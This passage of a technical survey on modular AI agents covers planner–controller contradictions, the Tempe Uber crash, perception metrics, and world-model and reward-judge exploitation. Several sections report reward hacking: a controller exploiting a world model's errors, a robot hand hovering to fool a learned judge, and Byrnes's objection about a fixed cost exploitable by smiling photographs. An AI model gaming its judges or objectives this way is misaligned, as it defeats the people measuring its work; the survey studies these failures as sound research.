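Li and colleagues tested 16 pairings of planner and controller on 200 Sokoban and 150 MiniGrid levels, with eight attempts at each level. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, sorted the failed attempts by cause. Of these, 85.0% involved a state mismatch and 31.1% involved disobeyed subgoals, with some involving both. Another 8.4% had neither problem and failed because of poor planning or execution.

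These shares don't show that mismatches caused the failures, since a long attempt has many chances to contain one. Of all the attempts in which the controller pursued every subgoal, 82.9% also contained a mismatch.

The table shows six of the pairings, first with screenshots and then with a text version of the same board.

| Planner | Controller | Mismatch, images | Mismatch, text | Success, images | Success, text |
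| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | Opus 5 | 26.5% | 9.6% | 86.3% | 95.9% |
| Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | 64.0% | 11.6% | 33.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.6% | 2.5% | 71.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.9% | 9.4% | 47.2% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | 44.0% | 41.2% | 23.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.2% | 89.8% | 8.7% | 20.8% |

Mismatch occurred even when the same model filled both roles, and it was more common when the controller was a weaker model. Giving the scene as text removed most of the mismatch for the strongest models, which means that much of it came from misreading the image. For the small Qwen model, text slightly raised the mismatch rate but more than doubled the success rate.

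A model can also contradict itself when it answers the same prompt twice. To measure this, Li and colleagues collected eight answers per role for each of 300 fixed observations. With images, two answers from Opus 5 differed about 27% of the time within the same role and 50.3% of the time across roles. The role itself therefore changed how the model read the scene. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were about 38% and 46.4%, so most of the disagreement between its roles was ordinary variation between answers.

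### Whether wrong facts cause the failures

To test causation, Li and colleagues took 300 Sokoban positions and changed only the extra information in the controller's prompt, keeping the image, the subgoal and the controller the same. Some subgoals were impossible, and for those the controller was supposed to return control to the planner. The useful version of the extra information consisted of relevant facts that Opus 5 had extracted from the image.

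| Controller | Hands back impossible subgoals, no facts | With facts | First move makes progress on achievable subgoals, no facts | With facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 94.5% | 69.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 91.0% | 39.2% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3.9% | 84.8% | 48.7% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.0% | 29.2% | 32.2% | 80.9% |

Without the facts, the controllers almost never handed back an impossible subgoal. Giving them irrelevant text of similar length or a form with random values made little difference, so the content of the facts mattered. When subgoals were achievable, the format may explain part of the gain, because a form with random values raised Terra's rate from 39.2% to 58.7%.

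Another experiment supplied facts throughout whole games. With Sol as planner and Terra as controller, correct facts taken from the game cut the mismatch rate from 61.9% to 7.3% and raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%. Facts from Opus 5, which can contain errors, raised success to 80.1%. With GPT-5.5 as the controller, mismatch fell from 48.4% to 10.4%, but success rose only from 67.8% to 72.2%.

Sol and Terra may have gained less than 37 points from correct facts. Li and colleagues describe this as a Sokoban experiment, but its figures without added facts are identical to the ones they give for Sokoban and MiniGrid together. In their separate Sokoban results, the same pair solved 75.1% of levels without added facts, so correct facts would have added nine points.

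Both experiments changed accuracy and agreement at the same time. With facts from the game, 90.5% of Terra's forms were entirely correct, up from 24.1%. The results are good evidence that wrong facts cause failures, but they don't isolate the effect of disagreement, because two networks with the same wrong facts would agree and still fail.

### Resolving contradictions before acting

ConPAct uses the contradictions while the agent is playing, without access to the correct facts.

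1. When control passes between the planner and the controller, the program compares their forms. If the forms match, play continues.
2. If they differ, the program pauses the game and sends both networks the disputed fields with both values. It doesn't indicate which value is correct.
3. The controller processes the image again and outputs a new form, a message and an action. The planner then outputs a new form, a message and a subgoal.
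4. The exchange repeats until the forms match, up to a limit of three rounds. Play resumes with the controller's last reply.

In the recorded game with the box above the player, the subgoal was to move left and then up, putting the player beside the box. Without the exchange, the controller moved up immediately and pushed the box against the wall. With the exchange, the controller's second form included the box, and the player went left and then up.

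Li and colleagues compared ConPAct with simpler uses of the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Method | Sokoban | MiniGrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model without a separate planner | 83.8% | 54.5% |
| One model that criticises and revises each action | 86.5% | 51.2% |
| Planner and controller | 79.4% | 53.1% |
| Planner and controller that fill in forms | 82.8% | 57.7% |
| The same, with new answers drawn after a contradiction | 81.1% | 56.0% |
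| ConPAct | 92.1% | 62.6% |

Dividing the agent made it perform worse than the flat version in both games, but ConPAct turned this loss into a gain of about eight points. Generating new answers after a contradiction also used extra computing, but did not improve on the forms alone.

The results are less favourable when the controller is a weaker model than the planner, as it is in the next table.

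| Planner and controller | Sokoban: planner's model alone | Pair | Pair with ConPAct | MiniGrid: planner's model alone | Pair | Pair with ConPAct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | 95.4% | 84.2% | 95.4% | 60.0% | 33.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra | 83.8% | 75.1% | 86.6% | 54.5% | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi K2.6 | 68.9% | 57.7% | 65.8% | 42.3% | 28.3% | 34.2% |
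| Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.5-9B | 22.6% | 12.0% | 15.7% | 22.8% | 13.9% | 13.5% |

ConPAct improved the pair in seven of the eight comparisons, but the pair with ConPAct beat the planner's model working alone in only one. A builder who can run the stronger model at every step may do better without dividing the work. The gains were also smaller outside the games. On OSWorld, a set of 361 desktop computer tasks, ConPAct raised full success by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points over the better of the flat and divided agents.

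Li and colleagues then removed parts of the exchange for Sol and Terra on Sokoban. The full method resolved 98.0% of contradictions and solved 86.6% of levels. A general request to review the scene, which didn't list the disputed fields, resolved 90.8% of contradictions and solved 83.2% of levels. When only the controller could revise its answer, 37.7% of contradictions were resolved, but the pair solved 83.4% of levels. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on getting the forms to match. A warning that makes the controller check the image again may be enough to produce much of the gain.

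### Training on corrected contradictions

A builder can also train the networks on such exchanges. Li and colleagues keep mistaken replies in the input as context but compute the loss only on replies without a detected contradiction, so the network learns to respond to errors without learning to make them. One version, ConPAct-S, uses games that two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol played with the repair switched on. Another, ConPAct-R, starts from recordings of a single model. Sol then adds the subgoals, forms and corrections without changing the recorded actions.

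With Qwen3-VL-32B as both planner and controller, ConPAct-S reached 39.7% on MiniGrid, compared with 15.8% for ordinary training and 29.1% for the best other method. On Sokoban, its lead over the best other method was much smaller, at 68.4% to 66.2%.

Much of the improvement came before the networks exchanged any messages. On Sokoban, the 32-billion-weight model had an initial mismatch rate of 35.4% when trained without ConPAct-R's selected and corrected examples, and 10.5% with them. The share of the controller's forms that were entirely correct rose from 50.3% to 94.1%.

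The exchanges that followed resolved most of the remaining contradictions, though not always correctly. Disagreement fell by 6.1 percentage points. Correct agreement rose by 4.8 points and agreement on a wrong reading rose by 1.3, so wrong readings made up about a fifth of the net increase in matching forms.

### What the forms can miss

A form is only a proxy for the information a network uses. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a language model's written account of a scene can differ from what drives its next action. The form also covers few facts. The Sokoban form records boxes only in the four squares around the player, so a box misplaced by one column may cause no contradiction until the player stands beside it. If the networks all make the same error, their forms won't contradict each other.

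The models in these games ran with their thinking mode off, which may have made misreadings more common than in normal use. The games also pause while the networks exchange messages. ConPAct used 1.43 model calls per action, compared with 1.06 for the ordinary pair, and on a robot the scene could change during the extra calls.

Many robot controllers output only movements and can't fill in a form. A builder would have to train an additional output to do this, then check that it reflects what the controller acts on. Giving the planner verified facts is simpler when a sensor can provide them. Contact information helped in this way in Hu and colleagues' simulations.

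### Lost tracking history in the Tempe crash

The planner in a self-driving car usually relies on information from a perception system, which can change or be lost before it reaches the planner. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had computed.

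The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never labelled her as a pedestrian. The software used each object's label to assign it a presumed goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. It combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
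| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary and along the left lane in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
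| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A single position doesn't show speed or direction, so after most label changes the software treated her as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software used her presumed goal to predict that she would move along the next lane. It did not predict that she would cross in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

By then the car could not avoid her within its braking limits. The software suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

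An earlier prediction could have made a difference. The car's deceleration was limited to 7 metres per second squared and could increase at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. By a rough calculation that ignores computing time, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour. It was 42 metres from the point of impact a little over two seconds before the collision.

Only some of this software consisted of neural networks. In the talk *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, Ranney, an engineer at the company, describes perception as mostly learned models and prediction as a mix of learned models and hand-written algorithms. The planning software enforced traffic laws and speed limits, and the control software carried out the plan. The talk covers Uber's system in general, not the exact version in the car. NTSB attributes the loss of tracking history to the system's design. Better training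 of the perception networks would therefore have made label changes rarer, but it would not have removed the rule that made them dangerous.

The crash had other causes besides the software. The NTSB named as the probable cause the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving.

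After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber also removed the one-second delay and added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It then ran a simulation of the new software on the sensor data from the crash. The software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. The simulation included all the changes, so it doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

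### Measuring perception by its effect on the plan

Ordinary scores for a perception network measure how many objects it finds and how accurately it places them, so missing a pedestrian in front of the car lowers the score about as much as missing a car parked behind it. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) instead scores each error by how much it changes the plan.

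*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains the resulting measure, the planning KL-divergence or PKL. The planner runs once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each run gives a probability for every position the car might occupy over the next four seconds, and PKL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. In simplified notation,

$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_t \sum_x p_t(x) \ln \frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)},$$

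where $p_t(x)$ is the probability of position $x$ at time $t$ with the true objects and $q_t(x)$ is the probability with the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two possible positions at one moment: stopped before a pedestrian, or further along the road. With the true objects, the planner gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and this moment contributes

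$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.76.$$

If the detector misses only the parked car behind, the probabilities stay the same and the contribution is 0.

In the 2020 paper's human study, people without special training judged different detection results for the same scene. Their judgements agreed with PKL significantly more often than with the usual detection scores.

But the measure depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner, and that builders should verify that planner first. PKL also treats the plan based on the true objects as correct, even if that plan is unsafe. If the planner drives on whether or not there is a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, a detector that misses the pedestrian can still score 0.

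### Training perception and planning together

A measure such as PKL can show that perception errors are changing the plan. Joint training uses the planner's errors to correct the perception network. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the networks are trained separately, the perception network learns to do well on detection scores that are only weakly related to planning, and the prediction network may produce forecasts that the planner can't use effectively.

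UniAD, a driving system from 2023, became the main model for joint training. Its single network has parts that detect and track objects, map the road, predict movements and plan. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes how the parts pass each other queries, which are learned vectors, and how a planner at the end uses this information to predict the car's next positions. Training optimises all the parts together to improve the plan.

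Such vectors could avoid one of the faults in the Tempe software. A vector can carry evidence for both "bicycle" and "pedestrian", along with signs of sideways movement, whereas a fixed label has to be one or the other. A small change in the evidence then doesn't have to erase the rest. Whether a trained network keeps this information depends on its training data, since discarding it barely raises the loss if the recordings rarely show people stepping into the road.

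Better visual features can improve every part of such a system. In *Visual Point Cloud Forecasting enables Scalable Autonomous Driving* (2023), additional pretraining of UniAD's visual network improved detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, including collision avoidance. The original UniAD tests compared its planned routes with recorded driving, so they didn't show how the car would recover after a misreading took it off the recorded route.

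Later systems kept the joint training and changed how the parts connect. *ALN-P3* (2025) traces the main steps. VAD replaced UniAD's grid-like maps with vectors that describe the scene more compactly, which reduced the computation needed. PARA-Drive and DriveTransformer improved efficiency by running their parts in parallel instead of in sequence. According to Guan and colleagues, World4Drive does not need people to label objects in its training data, because it plans from a learned internal representation of the world.

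These systems still differ in whether the plan can influence perception while the car is driving. Many recent planners refine a route by diffusion but treat the perception network's output as fixed, so any error in that output affects every refinement. *UniTeD* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) refines the perceived objects and the route together, passing information in both directions at each stage. Training adds noise to both, so the planner learns to work with imperfect perception. *UniTeD* reports better results on several benchmarks than earlier planners, including those that use diffusion only for the route.

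Even when the networks are trained together, people may not be able to see which facts the plan depends on. Many of the systems in Guan and colleagues' survey still produce object lists or maps, but a planner that receives vectors may use information that these outputs don't show. For example, a pedestrian can appear correctly on the engineer's screen but have too little effect on the route.

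## When one network's goal departs from the task

Joint training of perception and planning gives both networks the same loss, but most agents built from separate networks have several losses. A world model is trained to predict what happens next, a judge to recognise success, and a controller to collect reward. Each of these objectives is only a substitute for the task, like the subgoal rewards in feudal learning and the detection scores in driving, so a network can score better on its own objective while the agent gets worse at the task. The risk is greatest when one network trains on another's output, because it can then earn reward from the other network's errors.

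### A controller trained inside a predicted game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) divided a game-playing agent into three networks. The perception network compresses each image into a short vector. The world model predicts the next vector from the current one and the agent's action. The controller chooses an action from the current vector and the world model's internal memory. In a car-racing game, the perception network had 4.3 million weights, the world model had 422,000 and the controller had 867.

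They trained the networks in sequence.

1. An agent acted at random in 10,000 rounds of the game, and the program stored the images and actions.
2. The perception network learned to compress the images so that it could reconstruct them from the vectors.
3. The world model learned to predict the next vector.
4. An evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variations of the weights and builds on the best ones, trained the controller to raise the game score.

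Only the last step, training the controller, used the score. In the racing game, where the controller trained in the game itself, the agent averaged 906 points, just above the 900 required to solve it. Without the world model's memory, it averaged 632.

In the other game, based on Doom, monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counts as solving the game. The world model also learned to predict the player's death, so it could replace the game, and the controller trained only on its predictions.

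In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the world model's simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could also read the world model's internal memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

Adding randomness made such exploits harder. The world model outputs several possible next vectors with a probability for each, and a setting called the temperature determines how often the program picks an unlikely one. The table shows average scores for controllers trained at five temperatures.

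| Temperature | Score in the predicted game | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player acting at random survives about 210 steps, so the controllers with nearly perfect predicted scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the predicted monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so the controller had nothing to dodge.

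Higher temperatures brought the fireballs back. They also made the predictions vary, so a trick that depended on one exact sequence no longer worked reliably. The controller had to learn movements that worked in many versions of the game, and these were more likely to work in the real one. But too much randomness made the predicted game too hard to learn from.

The predicted score fell with every increase in temperature, while the real score rose until the temperature reached 1.15. A builder who relied on the predicted score would have chosen the lowest temperature, which had the worst real score.

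### Accurate predictions and good control

A more accurate world model may not help the agent choose better actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The world model learns to give the recorded next states a high probability, but the agent uses it to find actions that earn a high reward.

In one study, researchers trained 1,000 world models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for a simulated running robot, then compared each model's accuracy with the reward the agent earned using it. Agents with more accurate models tended to earn more reward when the researchers measured accuracy on recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when they used data from the whole range of possible states.

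Lambert and colleagues also searched for a model that was accurate but bad for control. They started with a model that earned the agent a reward of 176 on the pole task, and changed only its last layer, about 1% of the weights. The search aimed to lower the agent's reward while penalising any loss of accuracy. The reward fell to 98, and accuracy improved slightly. In one example they plotted, the planned actions barely changed except at one moment, but that change made control much worse.

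Ordinary training doesn't search for such models, so the experiment doesn't show how often they occur. But a controller does search for high predicted reward. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that it may steer toward the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. It may also do well with a poor model if it never enters the states where the errors matter.

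One fix Lambert and colleagues tried was to give more weight in training to states near a known good solution. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires a good solution before the agent has learned the task. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train the world model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the real reward, so improving either one raises the bound.

### Value equivalence

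Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what a world model has to get right for planning. Many planning methods estimate the value $v(s)$ of a state, which is the reward the agent can expect from there on. They improve the estimate by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

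Here $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ chooses in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $S'$ is the next state according to the model. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of value functions $\mathcal{V}$ if this calculation gives the same result in both:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

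The models can disagree about everything else.

Suppose the fruit-sorting robot can either carry the banana to the yellow plate or push it there. Pushing works 80% of the time, and both of the robot's world models predict this correctly. The table gives invented figures for carrying.

| Result of carrying | Reality | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the plate, stem to the left | 45% | 37.5% | 80% |
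| On the plate, stem to the right | 45% | 37.5% | 10% |
| On the floor | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Total chance of reaching the plate | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Prediction error | 0 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

The prediction error is the KL divergence, the same quantity that PKL uses to compare driving plans. Model A is far more accurate by this measure. But it predicts that carrying the banana will succeed 75% of the time, so a robot that plans with it pushes the banana instead and succeeds 80% of the time. A robot that plans with Model B carries the banana and succeeds 90% of the time.

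If a banana has a value of 1 on the plate and 0 on the floor, and the movement itself earns no reward, Model B is value equivalent to reality for these two actions. It is wrong only about the direction of the stem, which doesn't affect the task.

The stem would matter if the next command were to pick up the banana by it. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true one is left. A robot that must follow many different commands can therefore ignore fewer details.

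They also prove that ordinary training can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one. In experiments on small navigation, catching and balancing tasks, training for value equivalence led to better policies than training for accuracy, and the advantage was greatest when the model could represent the least.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) provides evidence for general prediction as a training goal. Its agent, Dreamer 3, was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. Blocking different training signals showed that its performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and less on learning to predict rewards and values. Selecting which details to leave out probably matters less when a network has enough capacity to represent most of the scene.

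### When a world model ranks policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives exploitation a formal definition. Let $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ be the average reward of policy $\pi$ in the real environment $\mathcal{T}$, and $J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$ its average reward in the world model $\mathcal{T}'$. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi).$$

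Model A meets this definition, because carrying is better in reality and pushing is better in the model.

The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Apart from trivial cases, the only exceptions are models that rank all the policies in exactly the order of their real performance. Even so, training may not find a wrongly ranked pair, and the agent may not lose much reward if it does.

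The paper also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead rewards can count that keeps the damage below a chosen level. This fits the common practice of predicting only a short way ahead. For example, the agent in *Dream-MPC* (2026) predicts a short way ahead and replans at every step. Its predicted and real rewards differed little on a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum.

### Exploitation in recent agents

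*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first imitated the players and then improved by reinforcement learning inside its world model, without playing the real game during training. Two features of this training guard against exploitation.

- A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the version that imitated people.
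- Half of the training sequences show players completing a task. The policy imitates these, but the world model learns to predict only from the other half, which the program picks at random. Otherwise, it might learn that attempts usually succeed.

In 1,000 real games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings. After practice in the world model, the agent also succeeded more often than the imitating version, which means that much of what the policy learned there was true of the real game. These scores come only from real games, so they don't show how many of the policy's imagined successes were false.

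In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) compared predicted and real performance throughout training and found severe exploitation. In the game, two teams of five heroes, Radiant and Dire, try to destroy each other's base. The controller trained in predicted games of 1,400 steps, much longer than the 15 to 20 steps that such agents typically predict. In real games, it played against the agent that comes with the game.

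In the first runs, the controller's wins as Radiant repeatedly rose to about 30 out of 60, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. No measurement from the predicted games tracked the decline, and the predicted reward had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins. Real kills and deaths fell along with wins because the heroes had stopped fighting. The predicted games gave too much reward for safely collecting experience points and penalized dying, so avoiding fights appeared to be a good strategy.

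On its original training data, the world model had predicted that defensive towers would fall at the right rate. In the final controller's games, it predicted 1.79 times as many falls as really happened. After training on the controller's newest real games, it predicted 1.16 times as many. To measure how this training affected the win rate, Kieto froze both versions of the world model and trained the same controller in each. The controller trained in the earlier version won 49.0% of its real games, and the one trained in the updated version won 58.2%.

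Two other changes helped to stop the collapse. In a comparison with one run per version, a penalty for moving away from the controller that had done best in real games so far prevented the collapse, while no longer deducting points for deaths only delayed it by about ten updates.

After all the repairs, the controller won 70.2% of 600 new games as Radiant, up from 33.7%. It lost every game as Dire, but the opposing agent also always loses as Dire when it plays itself. The opposing agent won all 300 of its own games as Radiant, so it remained the stronger player. Kieto ran the main training only once per version.

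Some of the world model's remaining errors match weaknesses in the controller's play. Heroes died less than half as often in the model's predictions as in the real game, and the controller's heroes took too many risks, dying 3.3 times for every kill. The model also predicted very few of the game's stuns, which briefly disable an enemy, and the controller rarely used them to set up a kill. Kieto did not test this link by correcting individual errors, and the controller already played similarly before the repairs.

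Robot world models make comparable mistakes. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a video model predicting a successful grasp when the same attempt fails on the real robot. Reinforcement learning in such a model rewards a VLA for grasps that would fail on the real robot.

The WoVR method starts some of the predicted attempts shortly before a critical moment, such as a grasp that failed earlier. This leaves fewer steps for errors to accumulate. After a first round of practice, the improved VLA makes new attempts outside the world model, and the world model trains on those. WMPO, an earlier method, also trains a VLA inside a video model but lacks these protections. The table shows success rates on two real robot arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 trials per task.

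| Training | Panda arm, banana task | Panda arm, all tasks | Piper arm, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 36.7% | 51.1% | 15.5% |
| WMPO | 56.7% | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| WoVR | 86.7% | 80.0% | 28.9% |

Even WMPO improved the robots' performance, so an imperfect world model can still be useful. But on LIBERO's ten long tasks, where both methods started from a VLA trained on very few demonstrations, WMPO left the success rate at 13.8%, while WoVR raised it to 35.8%. WoVR also uses a better video model, so these results don't show how much each protection contributed.

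One reason for the mistakes is that recordings contain mostly good actions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested six robot world models trained on expert demonstrations. They gave each model actions that experts would not have taken and compared the video it generated with a simulation of the same actions. All six did worse on these actions than on expert ones. Some videos showed a robot moving plausibly but not as commanded, and in others the image broke down.

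Training on a wider range of actions reduced the errors. For a model called CtrlWorld, the combined error for wrong movements and broken images fell from 0.0379 to 0.0293. Policies that are still learning need a world model most, but one trained only on expert recordings is least reliable for them because they take many actions that experts wouldn't.

Other results are more favourable. In *PlayWorld* (2026), a world model's predicted success rates for various robot policies had a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates, so a builder could use such a model to compare policies. A model that ranks existing policies well can still fail a harder test, described in the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), in which a policy trains or searches inside the model and so optimises against its predictions.

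### Learned judges of success

An agent can also exploit the network that decides whether it has succeeded. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) separates the reward an agent loses through errors in predicting the world from the reward it loses through errors in scoring the result. Scoring errors can mislead the agent even if every prediction is correct.

In a well-known case from 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. People compared short video clips of its attempts, and a reward network learned to predict which clip they would prefer. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. People judged these clips as successes, and the reward network learned the same mistake. A camera at another angle would probably have exposed the mistake.

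Many builders now use a VLM as the judge because it needs no training on people's preferences. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) tested this on a robot nut-assembly task, training the policy only on a VLM's judgement of whether the task was complete. The VLM's rewards rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, because the VLM often marked the task complete before it was. To address this, the paper uses demonstrations to improve the VLM's prompt.

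A judge can do well in a test before training and still fail in this way. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts to grasp the banana. Ten succeed, and the judge accepts them. In two failed attempts, the gripper hides the banana from the camera, and the judge wrongly accepts those too. It correctly rejects the other 88, so it is right 98% of the time.

Reinforcement learning now makes all 12 accepted attempts more likely. If hiding the banana is easier than grasping it, the robot may end up hiding it in 90 of 100 attempts. The same judge would then be right about at most ten of them. Hu and colleagues corrupted 10% of their success detector's checks without doing harm, but those errors were random and no network trained on them.

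*Rollback* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It replayed the recorded actions from eight failed real-robot attempts in a world model, five times each, and the judge classified none of the 40 replays as successes. However, the world model had already trained on these attempts, and the actions were fixed in advance, so no policy could search for a weakness in the judge.

### LeCun's proposal for built-in costs

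If a learned measure of success can go wrong, a designer could instead build some goals into the agent and keep training from changing them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed such an agent in the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its modules handle perception, prediction, memory, action and cost, and a configurator adjusts them to the current task (LeCun, 2023, talk slides).

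The cost module takes the place of a reward, and the agent tries to keep its output low. It has two parts. The intrinsic cost is fixed and measures how bad the agent's present state is, for example because it is damaged or low on power. The critic is a trainable network that predicts the intrinsic cost to come. The total cost of a state $s$ is

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, \mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, \mathrm{TC}_j(s),$$

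where each $\mathrm{IC}_i$ is a built-in cost and each $\mathrm{TC}_j$ is a prediction from the critic. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$.

In the fruit-sorting robot, such an agent would plan as follows.

1. The perception module estimates where the fruit, the plates and the arm are.
2. The action module, which LeCun calls the actor, proposes a series of movements.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
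4. The cost module adds up the costs of these states. A predicted collision would raise a built-in cost. A squashed banana might raise the critic's prediction, if complaints have a built-in cost and people have complained about squashed fruit before.
5. The actor changes the movements to lower the total, and the robot carries out the first of them.

In this design, training cannot change the most basic goals. A policy fine-tuned on new demonstrations might stop avoiding people, but a built-in penalty for getting too close to them would stay the same. LeCun has also suggested that such agents could be steerable, kind and empathetic.

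### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that the design might lead to such agents, but only if somebody solves a hard problem with the intrinsic cost. The intrinsic cost is similar to people's innate drives, such as the drive to avoid pain. An agent with only drives to avoid damage, save energy and explore would have no reason to care about anyone else. It would need other built-in costs for that, which Byrnes argues nobody knows how to write.

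No sensor measures human well-being, so a designer would have to train a network to recognise it from examples and then freeze that network as part of the intrinsic cost. The agent would compare many plans, including some that lead to situations unlike any of the examples. If the network wrongly gives one of these a low cost, the agent will choose that plan. For example, if the cost falls whenever the camera shows smiling faces, putting a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera could lower it as much as helping somebody would. The simulated hand exploited its judge in much the same way.

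One reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might solve the problems, including a separate controller for altruism. (H-JEPA is LeCun's name for the design's layered world model.) The reply concedes that the modified design would not be provably safe, but says the same of most other approaches. That is a fair point about the standard of proof, but it doesn't explain how to write a cost function that the agent can't exploit.

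In response to fears about AI, LeCun and a co-author argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. That may be true, but an agent that efficiently lowers a badly specified cost function could do harm without such a drive.

Fixing the cost prevents training from changing it but does not make it correct. A fixed VLM judge can still reward the wrong behaviour. The critic can also predict too low a cost, and the actor can exploit mistakes in the world model, as the Doom controller did. The configurator could reduce the weight of a built-in cost, and LeCun's paper leaves open how the configurator would learn to set the weights.

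The objection is still unanswered, although it doesn't prove that no suitable cost exists. How serious it is depends on what the cost has to measure. A robot can directly measure its grip force or its distance from a person, so built-in limits on these are practical today. Kindness would require a learned measure, and checking that measure against reality would be much harder than counting wins in a game.

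## Testing the whole agent and locating the fault

When an assembled agent fails, the network that makes the visible mistake isn't always the one at fault. A builder can find the cause by changing one part at a time and repeating the same trials.

### Scoring the whole agent

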